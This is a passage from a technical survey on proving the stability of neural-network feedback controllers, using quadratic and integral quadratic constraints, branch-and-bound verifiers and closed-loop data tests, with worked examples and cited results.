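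A validation experiment is useful if a dangerous plant would fail it. Suppose the data so far establish only that a − 2b = −1, and someone proposes the controller u = −1.2x. That controller fails when a is at least 1.2b, which, given the known relation, happens when b is at least 1.25. Adding a constant probe of 0.1 under the old controller makes x settle at 0.1b. If x settles at 0.125 or more, the proposed controller is unsafe. If x settles at 0.10, engineers can rule out plants with b of at least 1.25, to within the measurement error, but only for small deviations and slow signals.

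## Stability proofs that bound the network by quadratic constraints

Identification produces a set of possible plants, and engineers must then show that a proposed controller stabilises all of them. The exact test for an ellipsoid of plants can show this for linear controllers, but for a neural policy it works only close to the equilibrium. To cover a wider region, engineers can replace the network in the proof with simple inequalities that its internal signals always satisfy.

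### Taking the loop apart

Most of a neural network is linear. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the only nonlinear step is the activation function, a fixed curve such as tanh that acts on one number at a time. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), Yin, Seiler and Arcak pull every activation function out of the network, along with anything nonlinear or uncertain in the plant. A linear system remains:

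dx/dt = Ax + Bw, v = Cx + Dw

The list v holds the inputs to the removed blocks and w holds their outputs. (Yin and colleagues work in discrete time steps, but the reasoning is the same.)

The next step is to bound each block. A block lies in the sector [α, β] if

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0

for every input v, which means that its graph lies between the lines w = αv and w = βv. This is the simplest quadratic constraint. The functions tanh and sat both lie in the sector [0, 1]. So does the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged.

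The proof now forgets the network and keeps only the constraints. It looks for one Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx that decreases for every w the constraints allow. A sufficient condition is that

2xᵀP(Ax + Bw) + Σ λᵢ (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all x and w that are not both zero, where P is a positive definite matrix and the multipliers λᵢ are at least zero. The first term is the rate of change of V. In the real loop every product in the sum is zero or positive, so the first term has to be negative. The left side is linear in the unknowns P and λᵢ, which makes the condition a linear matrix inequality. Standard software can solve these efficiently because the set of solutions is convex.

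### One saturated input

The running example with u = −sat(2x) has a single block to remove. Its input is v = 2x, its output is w = sat(v), and the plant becomes dx/dt = ax − bw. With a = b = 1, V = x² and the sector [0, 1], the inequality is

2x(x − w) + λw(2x − w) < 0

Setting w = 0 leaves 2x², which is positive for every λ. The sector allows a block whose output is always zero, and the plant diverges without input, so the proof fails even though the loop is stable near the equilibrium.

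A local sector fixes this by bounding the block only over a limited range. For |x| up to r, with r at least 0.5, the ratio of sat(2x) to 2x never falls below 1/(2r), so the sector is [1/(2r), 1]. For r = 0.8 the lower edge is 0.625, and choosing λ = 4 gives

2x(x − w) + 4(w − 1.25x)(2x − w) = −8x² + 11xw − 4w²

This is negative unless x and w are both zero, because 11² = 121 is less than 4 × 8 × 4 = 128. V therefore decreases throughout |x| ≤ 0.8, and the whole interval belongs to the region of attraction.

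In general, a suitable λ exists exactly when the lower edge of the sector exceeds a/(2b), that is, when r < b/a. In this example, then, the proof certifies stability right up to the true boundary. It also covers uncertainty in the plant. Because the left side is linear in a and b, if one V and one λ satisfy the condition at the four corners of the uncertainty set, they satisfy it for every plant inside. With a and b between 0.8 and 1.2, this certifies any r below 0.67, the same region found earlier. The result still holds if a and b drift within their ranges while the loop runs.

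The method usually isn't exact for larger loops, so a failed search for a proof doesn't show that a loop is unstable. Exhaustive search over a region of states can settle some of these cases, but for certain classes of loops no algorithm can settle all of them.

### From one unit to a whole network

Local sectors in a deep network require a range for the input of every activation function. Yin and colleagues assume a range for the first layer's inputs, compute the range of its outputs, and use the weights to find the input range of the next layer. A second matrix inequality keeps the ellipsoid V ≤ 1 inside the region where the assumed range holds. A trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there, and the sectors remain valid.

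A wide assumed range loosens the sectors until the proof fails, while a narrow one leaves little room for the ellipsoid. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the one that certifies the largest region.

The first test of the method used a simulated inverted pendulum. The controller had two layers of 32 tanh units, and the motor could produce at most 0.7 newton-metres. The analysis bounded the plant's own nonlinearity, θ − sin θ, by a local sector of [0, 0.087]. This bound holds only up to 42 degrees from upright, so the certified region cannot extend past that angle. With the published mass and length, the motor could hold the pendulum still out to about 72 degrees, so the true region of attraction may be much larger than the certified one.

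Their second example was a car keeping its lane at 28 metres per second, with a steering actuator that could be wrong by up to 10 percent at every frequency. This error may have its own dynamics, so an inequality between its input and output at a single instant cannot describe it. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) applies to a total over time. If u is the steering command and q is the error, the constraint requires the sum of 0.01u² − q² from the start of the run to any later time to be nonnegative. Other IQCs first filter the signals, which lets them describe delays and many other kinds of unmodelled dynamics.

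IQCs can also describe the activation functions more tightly. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, so a unit's output can't jump while its input hardly moves, but a sector constraint would let it jump from one edge of the sector to the other. The "off-by-one" IQC captures this limit on the slope by linking each unit's input and output at one time step to those at the next. Adding it made the volume of the car's certified ellipsoid about 1.9 times larger. It also added 64 states to the Lyapunov function, one for each unit, while the car itself has four.

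### Controllers with memory

*Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to recurrent controllers. V becomes a function of both the plant's state and the controller's hidden state. The proof treats the hidden state as additional coordinates, so nobody has to interpret it.

Take the earlier controller that acts on a running average h of the measurements, with an averaging time of 0.5 seconds and a = b = 1:

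dx/dt = x − sat(2h), dh/dt = 2(x − h)

For |h| below 2/3, sat(2h) is between 1.5 and 2 times h. Under that sector bound, the function

V = 4x² + (2x − 3h)²

decreases everywhere except at the equilibrium. The set V < 2 lies entirely within |h| < 2/3, so it is a certified region. It is a slanted ellipse, which means that the permitted x depends on the memory. If the memory has settled at h = x, the proof covers |x| < 0.63. If the memory is empty (h = 0), it covers only |x| < 0.5.

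The value 0.5 is the best that any quadratic V can achieve here with a sector bound. Solving the equations directly gives a true limit of 0.85 for an empty memory. The proof gives a lower limit because it allows the controller's gain to vary over time in the most harmful way within the sector, whereas the real gain depends only on h.

The certified set must stay within the range where the sector holds. The earlier start at x = 0.9 and h = 0 is unrecoverable, even though the memory is within range and V is decreasing there. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), which describes the network by polynomial inequalities, similarly warns that in the local case, a solution to the optimisation problem is not necessarily a stability certificate.

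Gu and colleagues also build the proof into training. The set of stabilising weights is not convex, so they approximate part of it by a convex set around the current solution. After each training step they move the weights into that set. In simulated tasks that included steering a car and regulating the frequency of a power grid, the method reached higher rewards with fewer samples than the same kind of training without the guarantee. Their proof assumes that the controller's memory starts at zero, so any other starting value needs a separate argument.

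### Tighter bounds for ReLU networks

A proof based on sector bounds can fail even when the network is linear. The two-unit network u = −relu(2x) + relu(−2x) equals −2x for every x. Both units lie in the sector [0, 1], so the constraints allow both outputs to be zero, and the proof fails just as it did for the saturated input. A local sector doesn't help, because a ReLU is flat on one side of zero however small the interval. Slope bounds don't help either, because any constraint that holds for all functions with slopes between 0 and 1 also holds for the zero function.

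The ReLU has more specific properties. Its output w is never negative, it is never less than the input v, and the product w(w − v) is always zero. Writing w₁ = relu(2x) and w₂ = relu(−2x), these give two inequalities between the units:

(w₁ − 2x)(w₂ + 2x) ≥ 0 and w₁w₂ ≥ 0

Adding the two and subtracting the products w₁(w₁ − 2x) and w₂(w₂ + 2x), which are both zero, leaves

−(w₁ − w₂ − 2x)² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so w₁ − w₂ must equal 2x. The quadratic constraints therefore determine the controller exactly, and the proof for u = −2x applies.

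In *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU*, Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine constraints of this kind with integral quadratic constraints that link several time steps. As a test, they computed upper bounds on how much a small recurrent loop with two ReLUs amplifies disturbances.

| Constraints on the two units | Current time step only | One past step | Three past steps |
|---|---|---|---|
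| Slope between 0 and 1 | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 |
| Specific to ReLU | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.136 |

In this loop, a positive pulse in the first disturbance passes unchanged through one ReLU to the output, so the true amplification is at least 1. The best bound is therefore within 14 percent of the true value, while the loosest is at least 12 times too large. An engineer who had only the loosest bound might have rejected a good controller.

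The best bound took 1.3 seconds to compute, about three times as long as the ReLU bound without past steps. That is manageable with two units, but each past step adds states and multipliers for every unit, so the example is a poor guide to the computing time for a network with hundreds.

Other recent work extends the approach to more kinds of feedback loop. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) covers plants whose equations contain products of state and input, and says that its constraints on the network make the result conservative. *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications* (2025) covers controllers that receive measurements at irregular intervals. Methods that train and certify a network together mostly still use the simpler constraints, and *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial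 Training* (2026) lists the move to IQCs as future work.

### Disk margins for neural policies

Aviation regulators often state robustness requirements as stability margins, so a network with a certified margin could more easily take the place of a conventional controller. Junnarkar and colleagues, whose 2024 preprint appeared at the 2025 American Control Conference, certify a disk margin by adding one more removed block to the loop. In the linear theory, the perturbation δ was a complex number of size less than α. They replace it with a block, possibly nonlinear and varying in time, whose input v and output w satisfy

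∫ (α²v² − w²) dt ≥ 0

over every interval that begins when the loop starts. The activation functions keep the sector [0, 1], and a single linear matrix inequality covers both kinds of block.

This sector again allows every activation to output zero, so the linear part of the controller must meet the disk margin by itself. On the running example, the policy u = −tanh(2x) can't pass, but u = −1.5x − 0.25 tanh(2x) can. The second policy's slope at the equilibrium is −2, which gives the disk margin of 0.67 found earlier. For large x, the tanh term adds almost nothing to the gain, which is close to 1.5 and gives a margin of only 0.4. The inequality certifies any margin below 0.4 for all states if the actuator has no limit.

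After each reinforcement learning step, the program checks whether the new controller satisfies the inequality. If it does, training continues from that controller. Otherwise, the program projects it onto a set of controllers that meet the margin, choosing one close to its original weights.

The projection is hard because the controller and the Lyapunov function are both unknown and the inequality contains their products. In the running example with u = −kx and V = px², the rate of change of V is 2(pa − bpk)x². Replacing the product pk with a new unknown n makes this rate linear in p and n, and the gain is k = n/p. *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees* (2024), by the same three researchers, provides a matrix version of this substitution. In the disk margin problem, one multiplier still has to stay fixed during each projection.

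They tried the method in simulation on a cart carrying a one-metre flexible steel rod. The controller had two memory states and 16 tanh units, and measured only the position of the rod's tip. It had to meet a disk margin of 0.353, which guarantees a gain margin of about 3 dB and a phase margin of about 20 degrees. The reward, at most 4,000, was higher for smaller deviations and forces over two seconds.

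Averaged over three training runs, the certified network scored about 2,250. A linear controller trained by the same method, with the same guaranteed margin, scored about 1,500, and two networks trained without any guarantee scored about 3,000. Three runs are few for reinforcement learning. A two-second episode can also miss a slow instability, so the higher scores of the networks without a guarantee don't show that they were stable.

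The proof also assumes a rigid rod, whereas the controller was trained in simulation on a model with a flexible one. The disk margin tolerates some model error, but not enough to cover the flexible plant. With the published masses and damping and the usual stiffness of steel, the difference between the models stays inside the disk only up to about 128 radians per second. At the rod's resonance, about 244 radians per second, the flexible model responds some 32 times as strongly as the rigid one, while the disk allows the gain to rise by a factor of only 1.43.

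The real loop may well be stable anyway. The cart responds so weakly at the resonant frequency that the loop gain there would reach 1 only if the controller applied more than 2,000 newtons per metre of tip movement. That seems unlikely for a controller limited to 20 newtons, but this does not prove that the loop is stable. The flexible model is also linear, so engineers could check a trained controller by solving the same inequality with that model as the plant.

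The proof also leaves out the 20-newton limit. Cutting off a larger command acts like a loss of gain, and the disk margin allows the gain to fall to 0.70. On the rigid model, the margin therefore covers commands up to about 28 newtons, but a command that large leaves almost none of the margin for other errors.

### Staying close to a trusted controller

Stability alone doesn't guarantee that a network controls the plant well. In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (2023), Zenati, Aouf and colleagues bound how far the network's loop can deviate from a reference loop that starts from the same state and uses a trusted controller.

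Suppose that the reference loop is the running example with u = −2x, and write x̂ for its state. A network imitates this controller with an error of at most 0.1|x|, and its slope stays between −2.2 and −1.8. The deviation ζ = x − x̂ then obeys

dζ/dt = (1 − m)ζ + ε

where m is between 1.8 and 2.2 and ε, the imitation error, is at most 0.1|x̂|. Without ε the deviation would shrink at a rate of at least 0.8, so its root-mean-square size over the run is at most 0.1/0.8, or 12.5 percent, of that of x̂. Zenati and colleagues use the same decomposition with IQCs for the imitation error and the plant's uncertainty.

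This argument needs bounds on the network's slope, which can be harder to satisfy than a sector bound. The slope of sat(2x) is zero beyond x = 0.5. Two runs of the saturated loop that start at 0.8 and 0.9 initially move apart, although both later converge to zero. A slope-based proof for this loop therefore holds only up to x = 0.5, while the sector proof holds up to x = 1.

For a simulated robot arm, Zenati and colleagues calculated a worst-case relative error of 0.057, which limits the deviation to 12 percent of the reference motion. The largest values in two simulated runs were about 0.045 and 0.051. The printed derivation replaces the gravity term −10 sin θ with −9θ + 10(θ − sin θ), which is larger by θ, so the bound should be recomputed before use. The theorem also assumes that the output of the network's loop has finite total energy. A loop that diverged would violate this, so the method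 assumes part of what a stability proof must establish.

The second example from Zenati and colleagues was a simulated Mars lander, controlled by a network with three layers of 40 units that imitated Apollo-style guidance. The bounds were 10 to 20 percent of the reference trajectory for position and 1 to 2.5 percent for velocity. The descent began at an altitude of about 6 kilometres, so the position bound could allow a typical error of several hundred metres. The paper shows two descents that stayed within the bounds, one of which was a failed landing.

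## Stability proofs by exhaustive search over a region of states

A proof based on quadratic constraints has to hold for every block that satisfies the constraints, including blocks that behave nothing like the real network. Engineers can avoid this requirement by computing with the network itself and checking that the Lyapunov function decreases at every state in a region. The region contains infinitely many states, so a program checks a whole box of states at a time.

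### Bounding a box and splitting it

In the running example with u = −sat(2x), V = x² decreases wherever x moves towards zero. For positive x this requires

F(x) = b sat(2x) − ax > 0

and negative x is the mirror image. Take a = b = 1 and the box 0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.9. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. Here sat(2x) is at least 0.2 and x is at most 0.9, so F is at least −0.7. That doesn't reveal a violation, because no single x gives both extremes. It only means that the bound is too loose, so the program cuts the box in two.

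On the upper half, from 0.5 to 0.9, the bound is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which proves the condition there. On the lower half, the bound is −0.3, so that half needs more cuts. After three, at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, every piece passes and the proof is complete. This procedure of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

With better bounds, the search needs fewer cuts. Over the original box, sat(2x) lies on or above the straight line joining its values at the two ends, which is x + 0.1. Subtracting x leaves F ≥ 0.1, so the whole box passes without being cut. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because it uses the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

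*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a widely used program applies this idea to entire control loops. Alpha-beta-CROWN treats the plant, the network and the Lyapunov function as a single chain of simple operations, and encloses each nonlinear operation between two straight lines. For a ReLU whose input v runs from a negative number l to a positive number m, the upper line joins (l, 0) to (m, m), and the lower line is αv for any α between 0 and 1. Working backwards through the chain, the program combines these lines into one linear lower bound on F. This takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can do it for tens of thousands of boxes in parallel. When a box fails, the program usually cuts it along the axis where the slope of the bound times the width of the box is largest.

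The search treats an uncertain parameter or a disturbance as one more dimension of the box. For example, if b may lie between 0.75 and 1.25, the program searches over pairs (x, b).

The region to certify is usually a set of the form V < ρ, which is seldom a box. Requiring V to decrease throughout a surrounding box would be too strict, so Li and colleagues have the program check, for every state in the box, that either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box. Requiring the next state to be in the box keeps paths from leaving it while V is still falling.

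### Counterexamples and retraining

The program first looks for a violation by following the gradient of F downhill from many starting points. If it finds one, the result is "falsified" and the violating state is a counterexample. If every box passes, the result is "verified". If time runs out first, the result is "unknown", and the loop may or may not be stable.

Logic solvers are an older way to get the same answer. Given a region, they either prove that V decreases at every state in it or return a place where it might not. The solver dReal, which handles functions such as sine and tanh, also splits boxes and bounds them with intervals. It stops splitting when a box is narrower than a chosen tolerance and returns that box as a possible violation. The violation may not be real, so engineers test points in and around the box before relying on it.

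Counterexamples can also serve as training data. Suppose a = 1, b is between 0.75 and 1.25, and training on the nominal plant produced u = −sat(1.1x). A search finds a violation at x = 0.5 and b = 0.75, where the input contributes only 0.41 against a growth of 0.5. Retraining on this point might raise the gain to 1.5, after which the proof succeeds up to x = 0.7. If the region extends to 0.8, the search finds another violation at x = 0.8 and b = 0.75. Retraining cannot remove this one because even full input is too weak there, so the region has to shrink.

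When the system has several states, the loop retrains the Lyapunov function along with the controller, because that function's shape limits the region a proof can cover. Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced this joint training in 2019, using dReal as the checker. According to *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), their guaranteed regions were in some cases 600 percent larger than those for LQR controllers, a standard linear design.

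Li and colleagues note that training on counterexamples often needs a specially chosen starting point, and that the finished network may still be hard to verify. Certified training instead uses the verifier's lower bound as the training target, which is possible because the bound has a gradient with respect to the weights. On a planar quadrotor, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

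### How much larger the certified region becomes

In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak measured the benefit on a simulated inverted pendulum. The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a length of half a metre, and its motor can produce up to 0.75 newton-metres, barely enough to hold it horizontal. The recurrent controller has eight ReLU units and two memory states, so the closed loop has four states including the pendulum's angle and angular velocity.

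In one experiment, the torque could differ from the command by up to 25 percent. In the other, the motor delivered exactly the commanded torque, but a disturbance of up to 0.075 newton-metres acted on the pendulum. The second proof also had to show that the total deviation was at most 100 times the total disturbance. This limit was loose, since it would allow a steady disturbance of 0.075 newton-metres to cause a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 in radians and radians per second combined. The more useful guarantee is probably that the state stays inside the region.

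Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak started with a controller and a quadratic Lyapunov function obtained using matrix inequalities. They certified this pair with matrix inequalities and then with alpha-beta-CROWN. Next they trained a more flexible Lyapunov function, a quadratic multiplied by a neural network correction, both with the controller fixed and with the controller trained alongside it.

Training used random states together with states found by searching for violations, because random sampling can miss a thin band of violating states. Another term in the training objective rewarded a larger region. When the search stopped finding violations, the program simulated paths from further out and expanded the box around those that converged. Finally, alpha-beta-CROWN tested different values of ρ to find the largest it could verify. The table gives areas in the plane of angle and angular velocity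 (radians times radians per second) and times in minutes for verification alone.

| Method | Area with 25% torque uncertainty | Time | Area with bounded disturbance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Branch and bound, same controller and Lyapunov function | 6.0 | 21 | 8.2 | 9 |
| Branch and bound, trained Lyapunov function | 7.1 | 99 | 10.8 | 33 |
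| Branch and bound, both trained | 8.1 | 96 | 12.5 | 26 |

Most of the improvement came from changing the verification method. The first two rows have the same loop and Lyapunov function, yet the certified area is 7 to 8 times larger with torque uncertainty and about 51 times larger with the disturbance. Joint training then increased the area by a further 35 and 52 percent, respectively. The comparison is somewhat unfair to matrix inequalities, because the baseline maximised the area for a fixed quadratic function, while matrix inequalities can also be used to search for a better one.

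Exhaustive search is slow. With torque uncertainty, verifying the jointly trained pair took 96 minutes, about 3,000 times as long as the matrix inequality took, and training took another 19 minutes. A search this slow is acceptable for a final check, but an engineer who wants to test a controller after every training step would still need the matrix inequality.

Some of the difference between the two experiments has a physical cause. If the motor delivers 25 percent less torque than commanded, it can hold the pendulum still only up to about 50 degrees from upright. The limit is about 67 degrees against the largest disturbance. The certified area must therefore be smaller in at least part of the range, whatever the method of proof.

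For the jointly trained pair with a disturbance, the gradient search found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and alpha-beta-CROWN certified a region of area 12.5. This suggests that the final verification lost little area, though a different Lyapunov function might certify a larger region.

Another reason the areas are slightly overstated is that they include every combination of angle and velocity that the proof covers for at least one value of the controller's memory. In the earlier example with a running average h, the certified set reaches |x| = 0.71 at the most favourable value of h, but only 0.5 when the memory is empty. An engineer switching on the pendulum controller needs to know which combinations are certified for the memory value it starts with.

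### What the certificate covers

The pendulum certificate with 25 percent uncertainty is a statement about every combination of two things:

- a state of the whole loop, with two numbers for the pendulum and two for the memory, that satisfies V ≤ ρ and lies outside a small ball around the equilibrium
- a torque error w no larger than a quarter of the commanded torque.

For each combination, one time step of the model lowers V and keeps it at or below ρ. Because this condition applies to each step separately, the certificate covers both fixed and fluctuating losses or gains of torque of up to 25 percent.

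Everything else is fixed: the weights and the pendulum's length and damping. Measurements of angle and velocity are assumed to be perfect. The model advances in steps of 0.01 seconds using Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. A real pendulum moves continuously, and the certificate does not account for the resulting error. It also assumes exact arithmetic, so it ignores the computer's rounding errors.

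In the running example, this uncertainty set fixes a = 1 and lets b vary between 0.75 and 1.25, and the certified region for u = −sat(2x) is |x| < 0.75. Suppose the real plant has b = 0.8, which is in range, but a = 1.1. From x = 0.74, the deviation grows even at full input, because 1.1 × 0.74 is about 0.81, which exceeds 0.8. The state then leaves the certified region. Another plant outside the set, with a = b = 1.2, returns to the origin from every start with |x| < 1. The certificate implies neither stability nor instability for a plant outside the set, so engineers have to measure again and repeat the verification with a set that includes the plant.

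Any actuator lag, however short, puts the pendulum outside its uncertainty set. The set allows no torque error when the command passes through zero, but a lagging motor is still delivering some of its previous torque at that moment. Covering such a lag would require integral quadratic constraints.

One step in the procedure is also unproven. To save time, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak searched a tighter box around the set V ≤ ρ instead of the full one. They found the tighter box's edges by sampling and then added a small margin. If the samples missed a thin part of the set that extends past the margin, the program never checked the states beyond it. A verified bound on the edges would rule this out.

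### The ball around the equilibrium

At the equilibrium nothing moves, so V doesn't decrease there. Any box that contains the equilibrium therefore has a lower bound of zero or less on the decrease in V, and splitting the box leaves a smaller one with the same problem. With interval arithmetic in the running example, a box from l to m close to zero passes only if m is less than 2l. Each halving of the distance to the equilibrium therefore requires at least one more box, so no finite number of boxes reaches it.

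Verifiers avoid this by excluding a small ball around the equilibrium. For the pendulum, the ball has a radius of about 0.03, measured over the state and the torque error together. The search therefore proves that paths get close to the equilibrium, but not that they settle there. If the controller in the running example outputs zero whenever |x| is below 0.02, a small deviation grows to 0.02 and stays near that value, and a search that excludes |x| < 0.03 would miss this.

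The proof still needs a separate argument inside the ball. The usual approach is to linearise the loop and show that the neglected curvature is too small to matter. That doesn't work directly for the pendulum controller, because its units have no bias terms. Every ReLU input is therefore zero at the equilibrium, where the ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1. For the controller before training, the matrix-inequality certificate could cover the ball, because it includes the equilibrium. The trained controllers would need a new local certificate.

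Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, combine a local proof with a search further out. Take the controller u = −tanh(2x) and a = b = 1. The loop is

dx/dt = −x + (2x − tanh 2x)

where the bracket is the part that linearisation ignores. Its second derivative is never larger than 3.08 in size, so by Taylor's theorem the bracket is at most 1.54x² in size. The rate of change of x² is then at most −2x² + 3.08|x|³, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 0.65. A solver only has to cover the states from, say, 0.1 to 0.95, and together the two proofs certify nearly the whole region of attraction, which ends at 0.957.

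With more states, the two parts of the proof generally use different Lyapunov functions, so the regions they cover must overlap. Hu and colleagues require the excluded ball to fit inside a set that paths cannot leave, as proved with the local Lyapunov function. If the ball doesn't fit, the program rejects the controller and resumes training. Distances in the next table are in coordinates scaled so that each state ranges from −1 to 1.

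| Simulated plant | States | Radius excluded from the search | Largest radius the local proof allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model | 3 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Magnetic levitation of an iron ball | 3 | 0.04 | 0.062 |
| Inverted pendulum with noisy data | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

In all three cases, dReal verified the rest of the box. But Hu and colleagues estimated the curvature by taking the largest value over many sampled points, and the true maximum could be higher. As the last two columns show, the result tolerates an underestimate by a factor of eight for the Lorenz system and four for the pendulum, but only 1.5 for the levitated ball. Hu and colleagues also sampled only inside the excluded ball, whereas the argument uses the bound slightly beyond it. Both problems look fixable, since a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN can also bound derivatives.

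The method first identifies the plant's equations, which it assumes are a weighted sum of known functions, such as x and sin x. It estimates the weights from recorded states, inputs and rates of change. Extra functions do no harm, but omitting one that appears in the plant's equations causes the structural error described earlier. The first two plants in the table had noise-free recordings, so each proof covers a single plant. The Lorenz proof also covers only deviations of up to 1 in each coordinate, while the uncontrolled system has two other equilibria more than 25 units away.

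For the pendulum, Hu and colleagues used 50 samples and added an error of up to 0.01 to each recorded rate of change. Their proof covered every set of weights allowed by a bound on the total noise, which is the hard-limit approach that Gevers and colleagues criticised. This bound grows with the square root of the number of samples, which roughly cancels the benefit of the extra samples. Hu and colleagues found that longer recordings made certification harder, although it still succeeded with 1,000 samples.

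### How the cost grows with the number of states

Dividing each axis into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes for five axes and ten billion for ten. Branch and bound needs fewer boxes than a uniform grid because it splits only where the bounds fail, but the number of boxes still tends to grow exponentially with the number of axes. The pendulum problem already had five axes: two for the plant, two for the memory and one for the torque error.

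Recent tests often use plants with six states. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) considers a planar quadrotor with six states and a controller with two layers of eight units. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) also uses a planar quadrotor, but replaces its equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof for this benchmark covers the approximate dynamics, so applying it to an aircraft would still require a bound on the approximation error.

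Sharper bounds help with systems of this size. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses second derivatives to bound the motion of a six-state quadrotor over several time steps, which substantially reduces the number of splits. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also bounds higher derivatives, and verifies controllers for six systems on a graphics processor. According to the paper, verification can still become intractable as the number of states grows. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) verified systems with up to five states when the equations included random disturbances.

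The largest proof from 2025 or 2026 for a plant without special structure appears to be for a ten-state quadrotor. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, proved contraction, which means that any two paths in the region approach each other. Their test bounds a matrix over the entire region and then checks every combination of extreme values, which takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, checks for ten states. Training took less than ten minutes. The number of checks doubles with each added state, so 20 states would need about a million and 40 about a trillion.

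*SCORE* (2026) compares several approaches on systems of increasing size. Neural Lyapunov functions checked by logic solvers failed on systems with more than two states, although Hu and colleagues managed three on their own examples. Polynomial methods reached their limit at 20 states. SCORE's own method handled 500, but it searches for violations by random exploration and estimates statistically how bad the worst one could be, so its certificate is probabilistic rather than a proof.

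Proofs for much larger systems rely on the system's structure. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) verifies a line of 50 vehicles by treating each vehicle as a subsystem and reusing certificates where it can. This took 1,108 seconds on average, while retraining and verifying everything had not finished after four hours. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) covers systems with 1,000 and 9,000 states. It requires the dynamics to preserve order, so that a path that starts higher than another in every coordinate stays higher. The proof shows only that the system avoids unsafe states, not that it returns to an equilibrium.

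A recurrent controller's memory rarely has such structure, and each memory state adds a dimension to the search. A network with several hundred memory states is far too large for the general methods, even when the plant has only two states. Engineers who want this kind of proof therefore have good reason to keep the memory small.

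## Predicting a new controller's stability from data recorded under the old one

The proofs so far start from a set of possible plants. Engineers can sometimes do without that set when a trusted controller, the incumbent, is already running the machine. Before switching to a proposed controller, they use data recorded under the incumbent to predict whether the new one would also stabilise the plant. Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, in *A model reference approach to safe controller changes in iterative identification*, call a change of controller safe if it has guaranteed bounds on the stability of the true loop.

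### The probe the new controller would have needed

Suppose the incumbent is u = −2x + r, where r is a small probing signal, and someone proposes u = −kx. For any recording, engineers can compute

z = u + kx

The probe z is the one that would have produced the recorded x and u if the new controller had been running. It can be calculated from the recording without connecting the new controller.

*Checking if controllers are stabilizing using closed-loop data* (Lanzon, Lecchini and colleagues, 2006) bases its tests on the response T that turns r into z. For the running example with a = b = 1, the old loop is dx/dt = −x + r. Writing s for differentiation with respect to time (s = jω for a sine wave) gives x = r/(s + 1). Since z = r + (k − 2)x,

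T = 1 + (k − 2)/(s + 1) = (s + k − 1)/(s + 1)

The new controller stabilises the plant exactly when the inverse of T is stable. Here the inverse is (s + 1)/(s + k − 1), which is stable for k above 1. Engineers don't know this formula for a real machine, but they can measure T by injecting r and computing z.

For the earlier plants (1, 1) and (3, 2) and the proposed gain k = 1.2, a constant probe makes z settle at 0.2 times the probe with the first plant and at −0.6 times the probe with the second. The negative sign shows, without any estimate of a or b, that the controller fails on the second plant.

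The method assumes that the plant is linear and doesn't change, that the old controller stabilises it, and that engineers know both controllers exactly. The loop's response must also fade at high frequency, as it does in most machines. If the new controller contains an integrator, computing z directly could make it drift without limit. Lanzon and colleagues therefore split each controller into two stable filters. For the integrator u = −x/s, the filters are V = s/(s + 1) and U = 1/(s + 1), and z = Vu + Ux.

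### Reading the measurement by size or by phase

Let H be the measured response of the incumbent's correction, 2x, to the probe. In the example H = 2/(s + 1), and

T = 1 + ((k − 2)/2) H

In the small-gain form of the test, if the second term is smaller than 1 at every frequency, T stays close enough to 1 that it cannot reach or circle zero, and the new loop is stable. H is largest at zero frequency, where it equals 2, so the condition is |k − 2| < 1 and the test certifies gains between 1 and 3. If the measurement of H may be wrong by 10 percent, the true peak could be 2.2, and the range narrows to about 1.09 to 2.91.

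Every gain above 1 stabilises this plant, so the upper limit comes from the method, and the phase-based form removes it. T equals 1 at infinite frequency, and each growing mode of the new loop turns T clockwise by half a turn as the frequency rises from zero. If T is never zero and its phase ends where it started, the new loop has no growing modes. For k above 1, T starts at the positive number k − 1 and its phase starts and ends at zero, so the phase-based form certifies every such gain. For k below 1, T starts at a negative number and makes the half turn that corresponds to one growing mode.

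Engineers don't have to measure the phase at all frequencies. Once |T − 1| stays below 1, T remains in the right half of the complex plane and cannot complete another turn. In the example, this happens above

ω₀ = √((k − 2)² − 1)

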